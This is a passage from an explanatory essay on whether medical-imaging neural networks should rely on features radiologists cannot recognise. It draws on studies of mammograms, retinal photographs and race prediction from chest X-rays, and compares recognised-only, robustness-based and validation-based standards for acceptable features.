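In a preprint with the same title, Makino, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2020) called this fine detail spurious, on the grounds that radiologists can do without it. That doesn't follow, because a pattern can be informative even when other patterns make it unnecessary. They also suggested that the networks relied on the borders of lesions. This fits poorly with the finding about the marked regions, which presumably include most of the borders. In the version published in 2022, they conclude only that radiologists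 and networks use different features for soft tissue lesions.

The researchers also trained new networks on blurred images, which lack the fine detail. These networks separated malignant soft tissue lesions from other cases about as well as the original networks had on sharp images, so removing an unrecognised pattern seems to have reduced performance very little for this type of lesion. Blurring worked much less well for microcalcifications, where it removes information that radiologists want the network to use.

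The study included only about 30 malignant soft tissue lesions. It also used blur, not an adversarial attack, so the result does not show that the fine detail is non-robust in the 2019 sense.

### Retinal photographs and chest X-rays

In 2018 Poplin and colleagues reported that a network could predict risk factors for heart disease from photographs of the retina. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* says the predictions included age, sex, smoking, systolic blood pressure and major cardiac events, and calls this a discovery. It describes in similar terms networks that predicted patients' pain from knee X-rays.

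Researchers can check a person's age and smoking habits without looking at the retina, so they can test these predictions even if no doctor can see the pattern. It is harder to establish what the pattern means. Older people have more heart attacks, so a network that could estimate age from a retinal photograph would predict heart attacks to some extent even if the retina held no other information about the heart. To claim a new sign of heart disease, researchers would have to show that adding the photograph improves on predictions made from age alone.

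In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) examined this kind of alternative explanation in more detail. They trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from scans, a task that radiologists generally consider impossible. The main data were three collections of chest X-rays, each from more than 50,000 patients.

Accuracy here is measured by AUC, the chance that the network gives a random member of a racial group a higher score than a random patient outside it. Guessing scores 0.5. On new X-rays from the same collection, the AUC was between 0.97 and 0.99 for Asian, Black and White patients. On X-rays from a different collection, it was between 0.91 and 0.98. The pattern therefore still predicts race when the hospital changes, contrary to the premise that unrecognised features fail when conditions change.

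The table shows how well simpler information predicted race.

| Information | AUC |
|---|---|
| Body-mass index | 0.52 to 0.55 |
| Disease labels | 0.57 to 0.61 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 |
| Age, sex, disease and body build together | 0.64 to 0.65 |

None of these predicts race nearly as well as the X-rays do. But when Gichoya and colleagues trained a network on X-rays with the same distribution of diseases in each group, its AUC was only 0.75. Disease may therefore matter more than the labels alone suggest, or balancing the groups may have left too few training images.

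Attempts to find the pattern in the images also failed. Networks predicted race well from X-rays with most of the fine detail removed, and they did better than chance even on images of four by four pixels. They also predicted it well from X-rays with only the finest detail left, which the radiologists on the team could not identify as X-rays. In most cases, one ninth of the image worked almost as well as the whole. Covering the areas that saliency maps highlighted lowered the AUC, but never below 0.67.

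That last result suggests that part of the signal is coarse, perhaps coarse enough to survive a small perturbation. If so, it would be another case where robust and recognisable features differ, because that part would be robust but radiologists do not recognise it. This is a guess, since Gichoya and colleagues tested filters and noise but not adversarial attacks.

Later studies disagree about where such signals come from, and the answer probably varies with the type of scan:

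- In ultrasound videos of the heart, networks predicted age and sex well at other institutions, but predictions of race were less accurate and did not carry over. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* attributes what success there was to shortcuts through other characteristics that differ between the groups.
- In magnetic resonance images of the heart, *An investigation into the causes of race bias* found that networks responded most to areas outside the heart, such as fat under the skin and image artefacts. Predictions remained accurate with the heart removed and became worse when the images showed little else.
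- In mammograms, a network in *Generalisable deep learning method for mammographic density prediction across imaging techniques* reached an AUC of 0.95, compared with 0.81 for Gichoya and colleagues.

The cause is still unknown for X-rays, according to *Summary of the National Cancer Institute 2023 Virtual Workshop*, which mentions differences in general health and severity of disease as a possible explanation.

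An image feature can be good evidence of race without being good evidence of disease. Suppose a disease affects 20% of one group and 10% of another at one hospital, but 15% of both at a second hospital. A network that detects group membership equally well at both could use it to improve its diagnoses at the first hospital. Using it the same way at the second would make the network overdiagnose one group and underdiagnose the other. Whether a feature is evidence therefore depends on the label and the conditions.

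### Three versions of the demand

People who object to unrecognised features may want a model to use only features that people recognise, only features that stay predictive under stated changes, or only features that someone has independently validated. The table applies each requirement to the cases above.

| Pattern | Recognised features only | Holds up under stated changes | Independently validated |
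|---|---|---|---|
| Grey square in Decoy MNIST | Forbidden | Allowed for telling 0 from 9 if changes are small, forbidden if shades can vary freely | Forbidden |
| Microcalcifications | Allowed | Forbidden if the changes include heavy blur | Allowed |
| Fine detail in mammograms with soft tissue lesions | Forbidden | Forbidden if the changes include blur | Not yet allowed |
| Signs of smoking in the retina | Forbidden | Depends on the changes | Allowed if they predict smoking at other clinics |
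| Signs of race in chest X-rays | Forbidden | Allowed if the change is a new hospital | Allowed as evidence of race, not of disease |

One view is that models should use only features people recognise. Ross and colleagues come closest to defending it, since they require a model's rules to agree with expert knowledge. But they penalise violations rather than forbid them, because annotators may mark the wrong things. A strict rule would have excluded the retinal findings before anyone could investigate them.

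A rule that models use only features people recognise is also hard to enforce, even when every input is familiar. Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025) report in *Bias in vital signs?* that models can learn a patient's race or ethnicity from vital signs alone. *An Investigation into Race Bias in Random Forest Models* reports that measurements designed to describe breast scans predicted race with 60–70% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Doctors know what each of these numbers means, but a model can combine them into a feature that no doctor would recognise. A mask has the same limitation, because it restricts the inputs a model may use but not the patterns it may find in them.

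**Features that hold up under stated changes.** Adversarial training implements this version, with small perturbations as the stated change. Gilmer and Hendrycks favoured a much longer list of changes, and Engstrom and colleagues thought such a list would also help researchers better understand the features they want models to rely on. Anyone can test this version without deciding what people recognise, but the results depend entirely on the list of changes. If the list included heavy blur, models could not use microcalcifications, which radiologists need. They could still use the grey squares if it contained only small perturbations.

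**Any independently validated feature.** This version includes Buckner's proposal to trust patterns that many different methods agree on. It also covers the possibility, acknowledged in the 2020 preprint on mammograms, that unfamiliar fine detail near microcalcifications is a new biomarker, a measurable sign of disease. Of the three versions, this one fits the medical evidence best, because it can accept a retinal pattern that people cannot see while rejecting visible ink marks.

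Researchers usually validate a whole model, not individual features. Gichoya and colleagues showed that their networks work at other hospitals but did not find out what the networks respond to, so they could not check whether some future change would remove it. A model that passes tests at three hospitals may also fail at a fourth that differs in an important way.

A person can check recognisable features in a single case, an advantage that validation can't replace. If a network reports a mass in a mammogram, a radiologist can look for the mass and overrule the network if there isn't one. If the network relies on fine detail that the radiologist can't see, its past accuracy is the only reason to trust its result for this patient.
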